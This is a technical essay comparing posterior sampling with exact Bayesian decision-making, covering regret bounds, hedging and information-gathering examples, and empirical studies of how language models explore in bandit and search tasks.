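Posterior sampling is therefore a form of noisy optimisation in which the agent's uncertainty sets the amount of noise. An experimenter could test this by doubling the length of the record while keeping the average losses the same. The gap between two actions, measured in units of the noise, should grow by a factor of √2 for a posterior sampler, but double for a rule that adds noise of a fixed size to the total losses. Low regret can't distinguish the two rules, since both achieve it.

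Economists can model noisy optimisation in games with a logit quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses by softmax and responds to the other players' actual choice probabilities. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated λ for language models in a bluffing game. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one, and the opponent may challenge the claim.

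Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek V3 and two Gemini models in between. At λ = 1.11, a model is about three times as likely to make a claim worth one point more than another, and at 0.53 it is 1.7 times as likely. They advise against reading these numbers as measures of rationality. A rule that gave each model a fixed tendency to bluff predicted new choices at least as well. The formula used for the estimates also assumes different payoffs from those in the game the models played.

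Even a good fit would be hard to interpret. Multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the estimated λ by ten if the choices stay the same. Halving the sampling temperature doubles λ when the model makes its choice in a single token. The wording of the rules also affected GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed on 8% of its low numbers under the original description of the game and on 65% to 67% under two plainer ones. Claude Haiku stayed near 59% under all three.

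In the original data, Kimi K2 often ran out of tokens while reasoning and returned an empty answer, and the software recorded a fixed move in place of the model's choice. This happened in 1,274 of its 1,280 turns in the bluffing game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the estimate for Kimi K2 in the corrected version.

They also estimated λ in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, but the estimate was almost exactly zero for every model with usable data, which taken literally means that they chose at random. The fitted formula gives future rounds so little weight that defection usually has the higher payoff, and a softmax chooser with those payoffs could never cooperate as often as the models did.

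## What posterior sampling loses in a single decision

An agent that samples from its posterior gives up some expected payoff even when its beliefs are perfectly accurate. In the factory example it earned 0.64, while the exact Bayesian best response earned 0.70. Kang proves an upper limit on this loss that depends only on how widely the agent's beliefs are spread. How close the loss comes to that limit depends on the available actions, and the worst cases involve safe actions with middling payoffs.

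### The rule and its bound

Kang defines PS-BR for a player partway through a repeated game. The player has a menu of strategies that the opponent may be using, and p(g) is the posterior probability of strategy g, given the play so far. A plan s sets out what the player will do from now on, whatever happens. V(s, g) is the plan's expected payoff if the opponent is using g, with later rounds discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. PS-BR then has two steps:

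1. Draw one strategy g from the menu with probability p(g).
2. Play a plan s(g) that has the highest possible payoff against that g.

Under the player's actual beliefs, a plan is worth Σ p(g) × V(s, g). The exact Bayesian best response is the plan that maximises this sum. Kang's lemma says that PS-BR falls short of the maximum by at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)².

D is the disagreement probability, the chance that two independent draws from the posterior differ. Both draws produce g with probability p(g)², so the sum over g is the chance that they agree.

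The proof treats the opponent's real strategy as one of those two draws. As far as the player can tell, that strategy is g with probability p(g), and the player's own draw, g′, is independent of it. Let M(g) be the payoff of the best plan against g.

- PS-BR's expected payoff is Σ Σ p(g′) × p(g) × V(s(g′), g), summed over every pair of g′ and g.
- No payoff is negative, so leaving out the pairs in which g′ and g differ cannot increase the total. When they match, the payoff is M(g). PS-BR therefore earns at least Σ p(g)² × M(g).
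- No plan earns more than M(g) against g, so the exact best response earns at most Σ p(g) × M(g).
- The loss is therefore at most Σ [p(g) − p(g)²] × M(g).
- M(g) is never above 1 and the probabilities add up to 1, so the loss is at most 1 − Σ p(g)², which is D.

The argument rests on two deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that the sampler earns nothing whenever it draws the wrong strategy and that the maximiser does as well as somebody who knows the truth. Neither assumption holds in the factory. An operator who wrongly stops a sound machine still earns 0.7, and the maximiser earns 0.7 rather than 1. In the factory, D is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, eight times the actual loss of 0.06.

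D can also be large merely because a menu lists the same strategy twice under different names, since two draws can then disagree only in name. Kang has a sharper bound that ignores such disagreements, and the equilibrium results rely on it.

The limit also depends on the payoff scale. If payoffs run from 0 to 500 rather than from 0 to 1, the limit is 500 × D. In a repeated game, the scale covers the whole future, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 0.42 equals 4.2 times the highest possible payoff from one round.

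### Why the worst case needs a hedge

In the earlier problem, the hypotheses have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and an action earns 1 if it matches the truth and 0 otherwise. The exact rule earns 0.70 on average. The sampler matches the truth when its draw is right, so it earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average. The loss is therefore only 0.12, while D is 0.42.

A sampler never loses much in pure guessing problems like this one. If the likeliest hypothesis has probability m, the maximiser's expected score is m and the sampler's is at least m², so the loss is at most m − m², which never exceeds 0.25. With only two hypotheses, the loss peaks at 0.125, when their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

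If there is also a third action, a hedge that earns 0.8 under both hypotheses, the exact rule takes it and earns 0.80. The sampler still earns 0.58, because the hedge is not the best action under either hypothesis. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) describes posterior sampling as "probability matching", meaning that it chooses each action with the posterior probability that the action is optimal, which is zero for the hedge.

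The loss has grown from 0.12 to 0.22, and it keeps growing as the hedge improves, reaching 0.32 at a hedge payoff of 0.9 and 0.41 at 0.99. As the payoff approaches 1, the loss approaches 0.42, which equals D, so improving Kang's bound requires assuming more about the problem. But when the payoff is exactly 1, the hedge ties for best under both hypotheses, and a sampler that breaks ties in the hedge's favour loses nothing.

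The same sum of squares appears when researchers count mistakes instead of payoffs. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, define a mistake as any choice other than the best option. If q(a) is the posterior probability that option a is best, a Thompson sampler makes a mistake in a given round with probability 1 − Σ q(a)². They proved that its expected number of mistakes, over any number of rounds, is at most twice that of any other policy, provided the options are independent of one another. (An early version of GPT-5.6 found the proof, which settles an older conjecture.)

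In a single round, the sampler errs at most twice as often as an agent that always picks the likeliest option. If that option is best with probability m, the agent that always picks it errs with probability 1 − m, and the sampler errs with probability at most 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m), which is at most 2(1 − m). In the guessing problem, the sampler errs 42% of the time and the other agent 30%.

This result is reassuring about identifying the best option, but we can infer little from it about payoffs. An agent that takes the hedge earns 0.80, more than any agent that avoids it, even though by this measure it makes a mistake every time, because one of the other actions always turns out to be better.

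### Insurance, compromise and asking first

Hedges are common outside toy problems. Insurance is one. Suppose an act is dangerous with probability 0.01. The risky act pays 1 if all is well and 0 if not, for an expected 0.99, while a careful version pays 0.995 either way. The exact rule is always careful. A posterior sampler is careful only when it draws "dangerous", which happens 1% of the time. It earns

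0.01 × 0.995 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99005,

about 0.005 less than the exact rule.

That looks negligible, and D is small too, at 0.0198. But the scale runs from the worst outcome to the best. If 0 stands for $1 billion of damage, being careful costs $5 million, and the sampler's average loss compared with the exact rule is $4.95 million per decision. Over 100 unrelated decisions of this kind, the sampler has a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. The maximiser causes none, though it does pay $500 million for the privilege. (The sampler's expected bill is $995 million.)

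A sampler can be too cautious as well as too reckless, because the price of safety doesn't affect how often it chooses safety. If the careful option had a payoff of only 0.5, which amounts to spending $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, the sampler would still choose it 1% of the time. It weighs a small probability against a large stake incorrectly because it either ignores the danger or treats it as certain.

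Posterior sampling also does badly when the best decision is a compromise. Suppose a caterer thinks there is a 70% chance of 100 guests and a 30% chance of 200, and the loss from an error is proportional to its square. The best plan is to cook for the average, 130, which gives an expected squared error of 2,100. A sampler cooks for either 100 or 200, and its expected squared error is 4,200. Under squared error, a posterior sampler's expected loss is always exactly twice the minimum, because its own draw varies as much as the true value does.

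Asking a question before acting is perhaps the most important case for an AI assistant. In the guessing problem without the hedge, suppose the agent can ask which hypothesis is true, but asking reduces its payoff by c. Asking then earns 1 − c for certain, against an expected 0.70 for the best guess, so the exact rule asks whenever c is below 0.30. The sampler never asks, because it treats the hypothesis it has drawn as true and so has nothing left to learn. The same applies to deferring to a human or running a test before shipping code. Posterior sampling never takes an action just to gain information, although varying its actions does produce some as a by-product, which helps when decisions repeat.

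How much this matters also depends on what the agent counts as a hypothesis. Suppose the 1% danger is the known failure rate per use of a familiar type of equipment. Then there is only one hypothesis, so the agent samples it every time, calculates that the risky act is worth 0.99, and is always careful. If the 1% is instead the chance that this particular unit is defective, the same agent takes the risk 99% of the time. The payoffs and the probability of harm are the same in both cases, so an exact maximiser would make the same choice in both.

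A designer could exploit this by merging hypotheses. Kang uses the fact that a single averaged opponent can reproduce the player's whole forecast by taking each action, after each history, with the probability that the forecast gives it. A best response to this averaged opponent is the exact Bayesian best response. A sampler whose only hypothesis was the averaged opponent would therefore lose nothing, but it would no longer be sampling.

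### Averaging over several draws

The agent can also make several draws from the posterior and take the action with the highest average payoff across them. This is a compromise between using a single draw and using the full posterior.

In the hedge example, two draws both produce the first hypothesis with probability 0.49 and both produce the second with probability 0.09. In those cases the agent acts on the shared hypothesis, for expected payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3. With probability 0.42 the draws differ. The agent then sees an even chance of each hypothesis and takes the hedge. Its expected payoff is

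0.49 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.706,

up from 0.58. All of the gain comes from the cases in which the draws disagree. Without the hedge, the agent could only toss a coin between the two actions in those cases, and it would be back at 0.58.

| Number of draws | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.752 |
| 4 | 0.772 |
| 6 | 0.753 |
| Full posterior | 0.800 |

The agent's decisions don't improve steadily with more draws. With six draws, the agent sometimes sees five that agree, concludes it is 83% sure, and skips a hedge worth 0.8. With about a hundred draws, it gets within 0.002 of the exact answer.

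*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) examines the same trade-off in people, who often seem to decide from one or a few samples of the right posterior. It describes a reanalysis of data from more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. Their average answers matched a Bayesian model that weighs every possible sorting rule, but their individual answers did not. Each person seemed to apply one or a few rules throughout, and the popularity of each rule followed its posterior probability.

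Vul and colleagues argue that this can be sensible. A few draws often get most of the benefit, and if each one takes time, an agent can do better overall by making many quick, slightly worse decisions. In the hedge example, three draws would be best if each one reduced the payoff by 0.03. A single draw makes sense when stakes are modest, draws are slow and there are many decisions to make.

Rare dangers don't fit that description. An agent facing the 1% danger is careful only if at least one draw comes up "dangerous". That happens 2% of the time with two draws, 10% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. Vul and colleagues cite a statistics textbook's advice that 100 samples are often enough, but that it may take 2,500 or more to avoid discounting rare events. With 2,500 draws the agent would be careful more than 99% of the time. But calling a language model 2,500 times would be wasteful when an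 agent that can write down its probabilities can account for the 1% risk without any draws.

### What exact maximisation costs to compute

For one decision with a short list of hypotheses, an agent can find the exact answer by multiplying each payoff by a probability and adding up the results. In the factory example, this takes four multiplications. The usual defence of sampling, that the exact answer takes too much computation, is therefore not very convincing in such cases.

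Kang's own scaffold is a good test of the argument. It simulates each candidate plan several times against the one strategy the model has named. With ten possible opponent strategies, testing every plan against all of them would take ten times as many simulations. But the program could keep the number of simulations the same and draw a new opponent from the posterior for each one. The averages would then estimate each plan's value under the full posterior. They would be noisier, but the program could still choose plans that hedge between strategies.

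This would not need many more calls to the model either. The model is already prompted to score every strategy on the menu from 0 to 100, turn the scores into weights, draw one strategy according to the weights, and output only its name. If the model follows these instructions, it computes a whole posterior and then discards it. Changing one line of the prompt would make the scores available to ordinary software, which is better at arithmetic. The scaffold also has a second mode that calculates the weights from a likelihood formula, with no model call. In both modes, the designer chose to draw a single hypothesis, which saves rather little computation.

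Vul and colleagues point out that the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, which can be very large. Six variables have more than 3 million possible causal structures, and ten objects can be sorted into groups in more than 100,000 ways. No agent can list all of these for every decision, although an agent may be able to draw one of them.

Long plans are the other hard case. Game theorists often describe a strategy as an automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states and chooses an action in each. For example, "copy the other player's last move" needs two states. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) shows that if a player knows which automaton it faces and the number of players is fixed, the time needed to find a best response grows only polynomially with the size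 of the problem. PS-BR solves this problem after its draw.

Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, found that computing a best response is no longer polynomial when the player is unsure which automaton the opponent has chosen. It becomes polynomial again if the number of possible automata is known in advance. Roughly, this is because the player has to track what state each possible opponent would be in. Three candidates with ten states each give up to 1,000 combinations, and ten candidates give up to 10 billion.

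Uncertainty about the opponent also changes which plan is best. Kang proves that against a known opponent who remembers only the last few rounds, at least one best response depends only on those rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma with a memory of three rounds, such a response has to cover only 85 situations. An uncertain player may need to remember more, because a defection forty rounds ago may be the only evidence of what kind of opponent this is. The best plan may also start with a test, such as one deliberate defection to see whether the opponent retaliates. A program that compares a fixed list of plans will find such a plan only if the list includes it.

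PS-BR avoids all this work, which saves meaningful computation in a long game with many possible opponents. But the short, one-off decisions in which hedging matters most usually take little computation to solve exactly.

### Putting a Bayesian controller around the models

If models don't reliably maximise expected utility by themselves, engineers could leave the final decision to a program that does, as Papamarkou and colleagues propose in their May 2026 position paper. The language models stay unchanged, and a separate controller keeps a probability distribution over whatever matters for the task, updates it using each model's output as evidence, and chooses what to do next.

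One of their examples is a software outage with several possible causes: a memory leak, a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events), or a change in somebody else's software. Different agents read the logs, review recent changes to the code and so on. After an agent sends a message z, the controller updates its belief in each cause h by

new belief(h) ∝ old belief(h) × P(z | h)^α.

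At α = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A smaller α gives the evidence less weight, which is useful if the agent is unreliable or repeats another agent. Suppose the controller starts with beliefs of 40%, 40% and 20% in three causes, the first of which is a memory leak, and receives a report that is four times as likely if the memory leak is the cause. With α = 1, the report raises the belief in a memory leak to 73%. If a near-copy of the same agent then sends the same report, α = 1 would raise the belief to 91%, although the controller has learned almost nothing new. With α = 0.5 for each report, the belief ends at 73%.

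The controller consults another agent only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the cost of consulting. When the discussion stops, it takes the action with the highest Σ u(a, h) × belief(h), where u(a, h) is the utility of action a if the cause is h. The proposal targets the decisions that a posterior sampler gets wrong. The controller would take the hedge, buy the insurance at $5 million and ask the question when it costs less than 0.30.

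The approach is still a proposal, and Papamarkou and colleagues present their examples as starting points rather than complete systems. They concede that there is little evidence that agents controlled by ordinary prompts perform worse for lack of explicit probabilities, but they expect benefits in long, high-stakes tasks. They also accept that the exact value of a question may be infeasible to compute, since it depends on every possible answer and every further question that could follow. As a fallback, they suggest looking one step ahead or training a model to estimate the value. Looking only one step ahead can fail when two tests are useless separately but would settle the matter together, because the controller will never run the first.

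In an appendix on choosing which agent should handle each incoming request, they suggest Thompson sampling as one option and mistakenly describe it as "Bayes-optimal under the assumed prior" in classical settings. Thompson sampling has good long-run guarantees, but a different policy is optimal for the classical discounted problem, as Sellke and Valiant note. The difference is easiest to see on the last request the system will handle. Nothing learned from that request can improve a later decision, so a random draw can do no better than the best choice.

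Obtaining the probabilities is a harder problem. Free text has no built-in likelihood, so engineers have to estimate P(z | h) from past cases, and Papamarkou and colleagues warn that agents' own estimates of their chances of success can be systematically too high. Errors in the probabilities sometimes do little harm. In the hedge example, the controller makes the right choice as long as its belief in the first hypothesis is between 20% and 80%. Small errors matter much more in the rare-danger example, because the decision switches at a probability of 0.5%. A controller that put the danger at 0.4% instead of 1% would take the risk every time, and would do slightly worse than a posterior sampler using either figure.

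## What posterior sampling gains when actions bring information

In a single decision, a random draw cannot do better than the best choice. When decisions repeat, each choice also produces evidence that may improve later ones, and an agent that always takes whatever looks best now may never see the evidence that other choices would produce.

### An option worth trying

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round. It knows the first always gives a reward of 0.6. The second also gives a fixed reward, but the agent doesn't know whether it is 0.9 (probability 0.3) or 0.2 (probability 0.7). Trying it once reveals which.

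A sampler can now be compared with two exact standards. One is the best response for the present round, which ignores the information gained from an action. The second option has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so a round-by-round maximiser always chooses the first option, worth 0.6, and never learns the second option's payoff.

The other standard is the Bayes-adaptive policy, which is exactly optimal over all the rounds together and so includes the value of the information each action brings. Trying the second option lowers the expected reward in the present round by 0.6 − 0.41 = 0.19. With probability 0.3, it reveals an option whose reward is 0.3 higher in every later round, so the expected gain is 0.09 per later round. Two later rounds add 0.18, slightly less than the 0.19 lost, and three add 0.27. The Bayes-adaptive policy therefore tries the second option immediately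 if at least four rounds remain, including the present one, and otherwise never tries it. Kang's exact best response in a repeated game is a policy of this kind, because it is a plan for the rest of the game.

In each round until it has tried the second option, a posterior sampler draws the hypothesis "0.9" with probability 0.3 and, if it does, tries that option. This probability doesn't depend on the number of rounds left, so the sampler may wait too long, and may even try the option in the last round, when the information is no longer useful. The table gives each agent's expected total payoff.

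| Rounds | Round-by-round maximiser | Posterior sampler | Bayes-adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.42 | 6.62 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 68.51 | 68.72 |

In games of five or more rounds, the sampler beats the maximiser. It stays within 0.21 of the Bayes-adaptive policy however long the game lasts. In a long game, it waits 2.3 rounds on average before it tries the second option, and it loses 0.09 for each round it waits.

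The Bayes-adaptive policy is easy to find here because one trial removes all the uncertainty. Usually, finding it requires planning for every belief the agent might hold. With five options that either succeed or fail, there are about 4 trillion possible tallies of successes and failures after 100 rounds. Arumugam and Griffiths describe the exact problem as often intractable even in the simplest classes of environment, with very few exceptions. This is a much better reason to sample than the difficulty of computing a one-off decision.

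### Regret and its bounds

Regret is the total reward an agent misses because it did not know the best option from the start. Bayesian regret is the average of that loss over the agent's prior. In the example, an agent that knew what the second option paid would earn 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 per round on average. Over n rounds, the maximiser has a Bayesian regret of 0.09n, which grows without limit. The Bayes-adaptive policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.28 for any n of four or more. The sampler has a Bayesian regret of 0.49 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), which approaches 0.49 as n grows.

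Most problems are noisier than this, and even a good agent's regret keeps growing. The goal is then for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved that it does for Thompson sampling in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. They define an information ratio for each round:

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (expected information gained about which action is best).

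If Γ never exceeds some number G, then

Bayesian regret over T rounds ≤ √(G × H × T),

where H is the entropy of the prior over which action is best. The proof is short. By definition, the expected regret in a round is √(Γ × information gained), so the agent can lose a lot only while it is learning a lot. The total it can learn about the best action is at most H. Total regret is largest when this learning spreads evenly over the rounds, at H/T per round, and T × √(G × H/T) is the bound.

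For K options, G can always be set to K/2. If each option's average reward is a linear function of d known features, G is d/2, because trying one option also teaches the agent about the others. For a thousand options described by five features, G is therefore 5/2 instead of 500. The bound is also small when H is small, which happens when the agent's prior makes it nearly sure which option is best.

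The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, rewards within a range of width 1, and outcomes drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Its guarantee is an average over the agent's own prior, so it does not cover an agent whose prior is badly wrong.

The bound can be loose. In the example, it is 7.8 after 100 rounds, while the sampler's regret is 0.49. A common test for language models has five options, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the others 40%. If each is equally likely to be the best, the bound after 100 rounds is 20, which is exactly what an agent would lose by picking a wrong option every time. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 200 out of a possible 2,000. The theorem therefore constrains regret in the long run, but hardly at all in experiments of the length that researchers usually run on language models.

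Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a similar bound for tasks with several steps. They analysed Strens's algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning (PSRL). The agent acts in episodes of τ steps, in an environment with S states and A actions. At the start of each episode it draws one complete environment from its posterior, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. Over T steps, its Bayesian regret is at most of the order of

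τS√(AT log(SAT)).

The result holds for any prior, provided that the true environment really is a draw from it.

Regret depends on the best policy for the true environment, which nobody knows. The main step in the proof gets around this by using the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both on average, and the agent can calculate it for the sampled one. So expected regret equals the average gap between the reward the agent predicts under its sample and the reward its policy earns in the true environment. This prediction error shrinks as the agent collects data about the parts of the environment its policy visits.

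Osband and colleagues say in a footnote that PSRL is "neither Bayes-optimal, nor a direct approximation" of the optimum. Their guarantee also depends on the environment restarting after each episode of τ steps, which limits the loss from any mistake to that episode.

### When the environment never starts afresh

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumption of episodes and nearly every other assumption about the environment. The agent may face any environment in a countable list, such as all computable ones. The environment's state may be hidden, its behavior may depend on the entire past, and it may contain regions the agent can never leave. The agent draws an environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for it long enough to cover nearly all of the future that matters to its objective, then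 draws again.

They proved that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected difference between the value of its policy and the best possible value goes to zero, whichever environment on the list is the true one. Bayes-optimal agents generally lack this property. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Laurent Orseau with proving that the Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal in some computable environments.

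The Bayes-adaptive policy is optimal in expectation but can still choose the worse option forever, as the two-option example shows. Suppose the game never ends and each round counts half as much as the one before, so that all later rounds together count as much as the present one. Trying the second option still loses 0.19 in expected payoff now and gains only 0.09 later, so the Bayes-adaptive policy never tries it. If the option does pay 0.9, the agent misses 0.3 in every round. The sampler eventually draws "0.9", tries the option, and behaves optimally from then on.

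The Bayes-adaptive agent chose correctly by its own standards. Given its prior and its preference for earlier reward, it expected to gain less from the experiment than it would give up, and on average over that prior it collects more reward than the sampler. Asymptotic optimality is a different standard, which requires the agent to eventually behave well in every environment it considers possible, including those it thought unlikely. Leike and colleagues write that a Bayesian agent "does not explore enough to lose the prior's bias". With a bad enough prior, it can stick to an arbitrarily bad policy as long as that policy yields some reward.

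The sampler escapes because the posterior probability of the true environment never goes to zero. It therefore keeps drawing the true environment, along with every other surviving hypothesis, and follows each one's best policy long enough to see the results. If two surviving hypotheses disagreed about those results, the evidence would count against one of them. Eventually, the survivors agree about the results of all their best policies. A policy that is best under one of them is then nearly best under the truth, even if the agent never finds out which environment it is in.

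This guarantee doesn't include a rate, so the agent may take any length of time to improve. It also allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become rare. Leike and colleagues give an example with a blocked path that might open at some unknown later date. Each failed check rules out only the dates that have passed, so the sampler keeps giving up reward to check again.

Traps are more worrying, because a sampler that draws the hypothesis "there is treasure in the pit" jumps in and cannot get out. Every action is then equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all the traps, since any of them might hold something valuable. To prove that regret grows more slowly than time, they had to assume that an agent can always win back most of the available value by switching to the best policy, however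 long it has behaved badly. That assumption fails for an agent that can delete a database or spend all its money.

They also describe a class of bandits in which sampling does badly. One option pays slightly less than 1. Among n others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. With n = 100 and a safe payoff of 0.999, the Bayes-adaptive policy takes the safe option in all 100 rounds and has a regret of 0.1. The sampler instead guesses which option pays 1 and acts as if the guess were certain. On average it tries about 50 worthless options before it finds the right one, for a regret of about 50. This is the same loss from not hedging, repeated until the uncertainty is resolved.

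### An agent built from model calls

These results concern an idealised algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths designed their three-model version of PSRL to carry its exploration into tasks that have no convenient statistical form. In Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to find a hidden five-letter word, it works like this:

1. The agent starts with a written "posterior", which at first says that all English words of five different letters are equally likely.
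2. A sampling model reads this text and names one word that could be the target.
3. An acting model enters letters as it would if that word were the target. After each letter, the game reports whether it is in the right place, belongs somewhere else in the word, or does not occur.
4. When the attempt is over, an updating model reads the whole record and rewrites the posterior, including what is still uncertain. The agent then returns to step 2.

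None of the prompts tells a model to explore. Whatever exploration occurs comes from the order of the steps.

They compared the agent with three other designs. Reflexion has a model write advice to itself after each attempt. In-Context Reinforcement Learning (ICRL) shows the model all or some of its earlier attempts. In-Context Policy Iteration uses models to simulate what would follow from each action, then takes the action that looks best. Most runs used GPT-4o.

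The posterior-sampling agent explored most effectively in Wordle and in a combination lock task. The lock's code had three different digits, which gave 720 possible codes, and the agent had eight attempts to find it. In-Context Policy Iteration never received a reward in either task and ended up acting at random. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent in Wordle, but the best rival agent with DeepSeek-R1 was still not significantly better than the posterior-sampling agent with GPT-4o.

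RiverSwim is a harder test because its outcomes are random. The agent starts at one end of a river, where it can collect 0.005 by drifting with the current. The other end has a reward of 1, but each stroke against the current succeeds only 35% of the time. With GPT-4o, the posterior-sampling agent's regret grew linearly, even though Arumugam and Griffiths had shortened the river to three positions. With o1-mini, its regret was about as low as that of ordinary PSRL. Reflexion stopped trying for the larger reward after early failures and collected the 0.005 instead. ICRL found the best policy by chance in just over a quarter of its trials and went back to the small reward in 60% of them. The planning errors returned on a longer river.

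In the last task, the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's technical problem by asking questions or suggesting fixes. When GPT-4o wrote its own list of possible causes, the true one was sometimes missing, and the agent could not add it. Even so, no other agent did significantly better. When the researchers made sure the true solution was on the list, the agent did far better than the others. A deployed agent would not get this help, but the result shows how much the method depends on a good list of hypotheses.

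Only the five-option bandit compares the agent directly with ordinary Thompson sampling. With the sampling model at a temperature of 1.2, the agent had lower regret than Thompson sampling over 100 rounds. This may not mean it explored better, because exploring too little often lowers regret in a short run. Arumugam and Griffiths expected regret in the greedy-looking trials at a temperature of 1 to grow linearly if those trials had gone on longer. With 20 to 40 trials per task, the experiments are good evidence that the scaffold explores better than three popular designs did at the time, but weaker evidence that it explores in the proportions Thompson sampling requires.

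### Whether models explore without a scaffold

A posterior sampler stays as uncertain about an option it has never tried as it was at the start, so it keeps drawing hypotheses in which that option is the best. It narrows its choices only as fast as the evidence allows. If unaided models were posterior samplers, they would explore in the same way.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, were among the first to check. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the bandit with success rates of 60% and 40%, and varied the prompt in dozens of ways. The models usually failed by never choosing the best option again after some early round, which they call a suffix failure. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of 500-round runs, much like a greedy algorithm and very unlike Thompson sampling.

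The only combination that explored about as well as Thompson sampling was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and replaced the raw record with each option's number of trials and average reward. Those numbers are the sufficient statistics for this problem, so the researchers' program had already done part of the updating. The temperature was zero, so the program made no random draws from the model's probabilities. The success therefore came from deliberate reasoning about what to try next and is not evidence that the model was sampling.

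These models are long obsolete, but studies of newer ones have found similar behaviour. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on bandits with 10 or 20 options and 50 rounds. With 10 options and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the options on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 options, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models did almost all their exploring in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best option they had found.

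The smallest model also chose an action 96% of the time when that action appeared many times in its record, regardless of the reward. A model that treated its own past choices as an expert's would do the same, as in the example of the prize and the frog. The largest model chose the repeated action only 14% of the time and was greedy instead. Reinforcement learning on bandit rewards made the models explore more, but still less than they should have.

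Reasoning may change the kind of exploration as well as the amount. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) separates random exploration, which is variation in choices, from directed exploration, which favours an option because the agent knows little about it. Models without a thinking mode showed more random exploration than people and less directed exploration. Thinking increased directed exploration and lowered regret, and in a bandit with fixed rewards some thinking models behaved much like people. When the rewards drifted, directed exploration almost disappeared. Thompson sampling explores through random draws whose spread depends on uncertainty, so a shift towards directed exploration improves a model's performance on the task but doesn't bring it closer to posterior sampling.

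*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models. Each model had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two assistants with success rates of 60% and 50%. GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model all settled on one assistant within a few rounds and stayed with it, so in most of the 30 runs they chose the better assistant either nearly always or almost never.

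A true posterior sampler could not become this certain so early. Suppose an agent has tried each assistant 20 times and seen 12 successes from the first and 10 from the second. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the first is better is only about 73%, so a sampler would still send roughly one question in four to the second. The models are much greedier than this, choosing the assistant with the better record too often.

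A Bayes-adaptive policy can also explore less than a sampler, as it does in the first example when fewer than four rounds remain, so a model that explores little may not be making a mistake. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where this reasoning does not apply. A model has a fixed number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the best node in a tree, or the best setting of a group of switches. Only its best find counts, so it loses no reward by looking elsewhere. In the tree, with 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% of the maximum, while a few lines of code that chose partly at random and partly favoured promising branches reached 97%. On the curve, GPT-5 scored 85% with 36 queries and 72% with 48, while a simple program scored 94% and 97%.

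Splitting the same number of queries among several separate runs improved the models' results. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that this cannot help an agent that already searches optimally in these tasks. It helps a model that gets stuck, because each new run starts without the early finds that kept the previous run stuck. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analyzed 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long interactive tasks and found limited exploration in 38. Because the analysis covered only failures, it does not show how often the model explored well.

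*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* compares language models with Thompson sampling most directly. Five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, chose batches of experiments from seven real datasets on proteins, catalysts and other materials. The researchers fitted one statistical model to the data, then measured how far the language models, Thompson sampling and five other standard strategies each favoured candidates with high predicted value and candidates with high uncertainty. The language models chose low-uncertainty candidates more often than any standard strategy did. Models that reasoned covered less of the search space than even a method that changes one feature of the best candidate at a time.

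The models intended to explore. Their written reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, and they picked candidates they had described as exploratory. But those candidates were close to ones already in the prompt, so a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to more novel choices. Removing the record of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration, while a tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped only partly.

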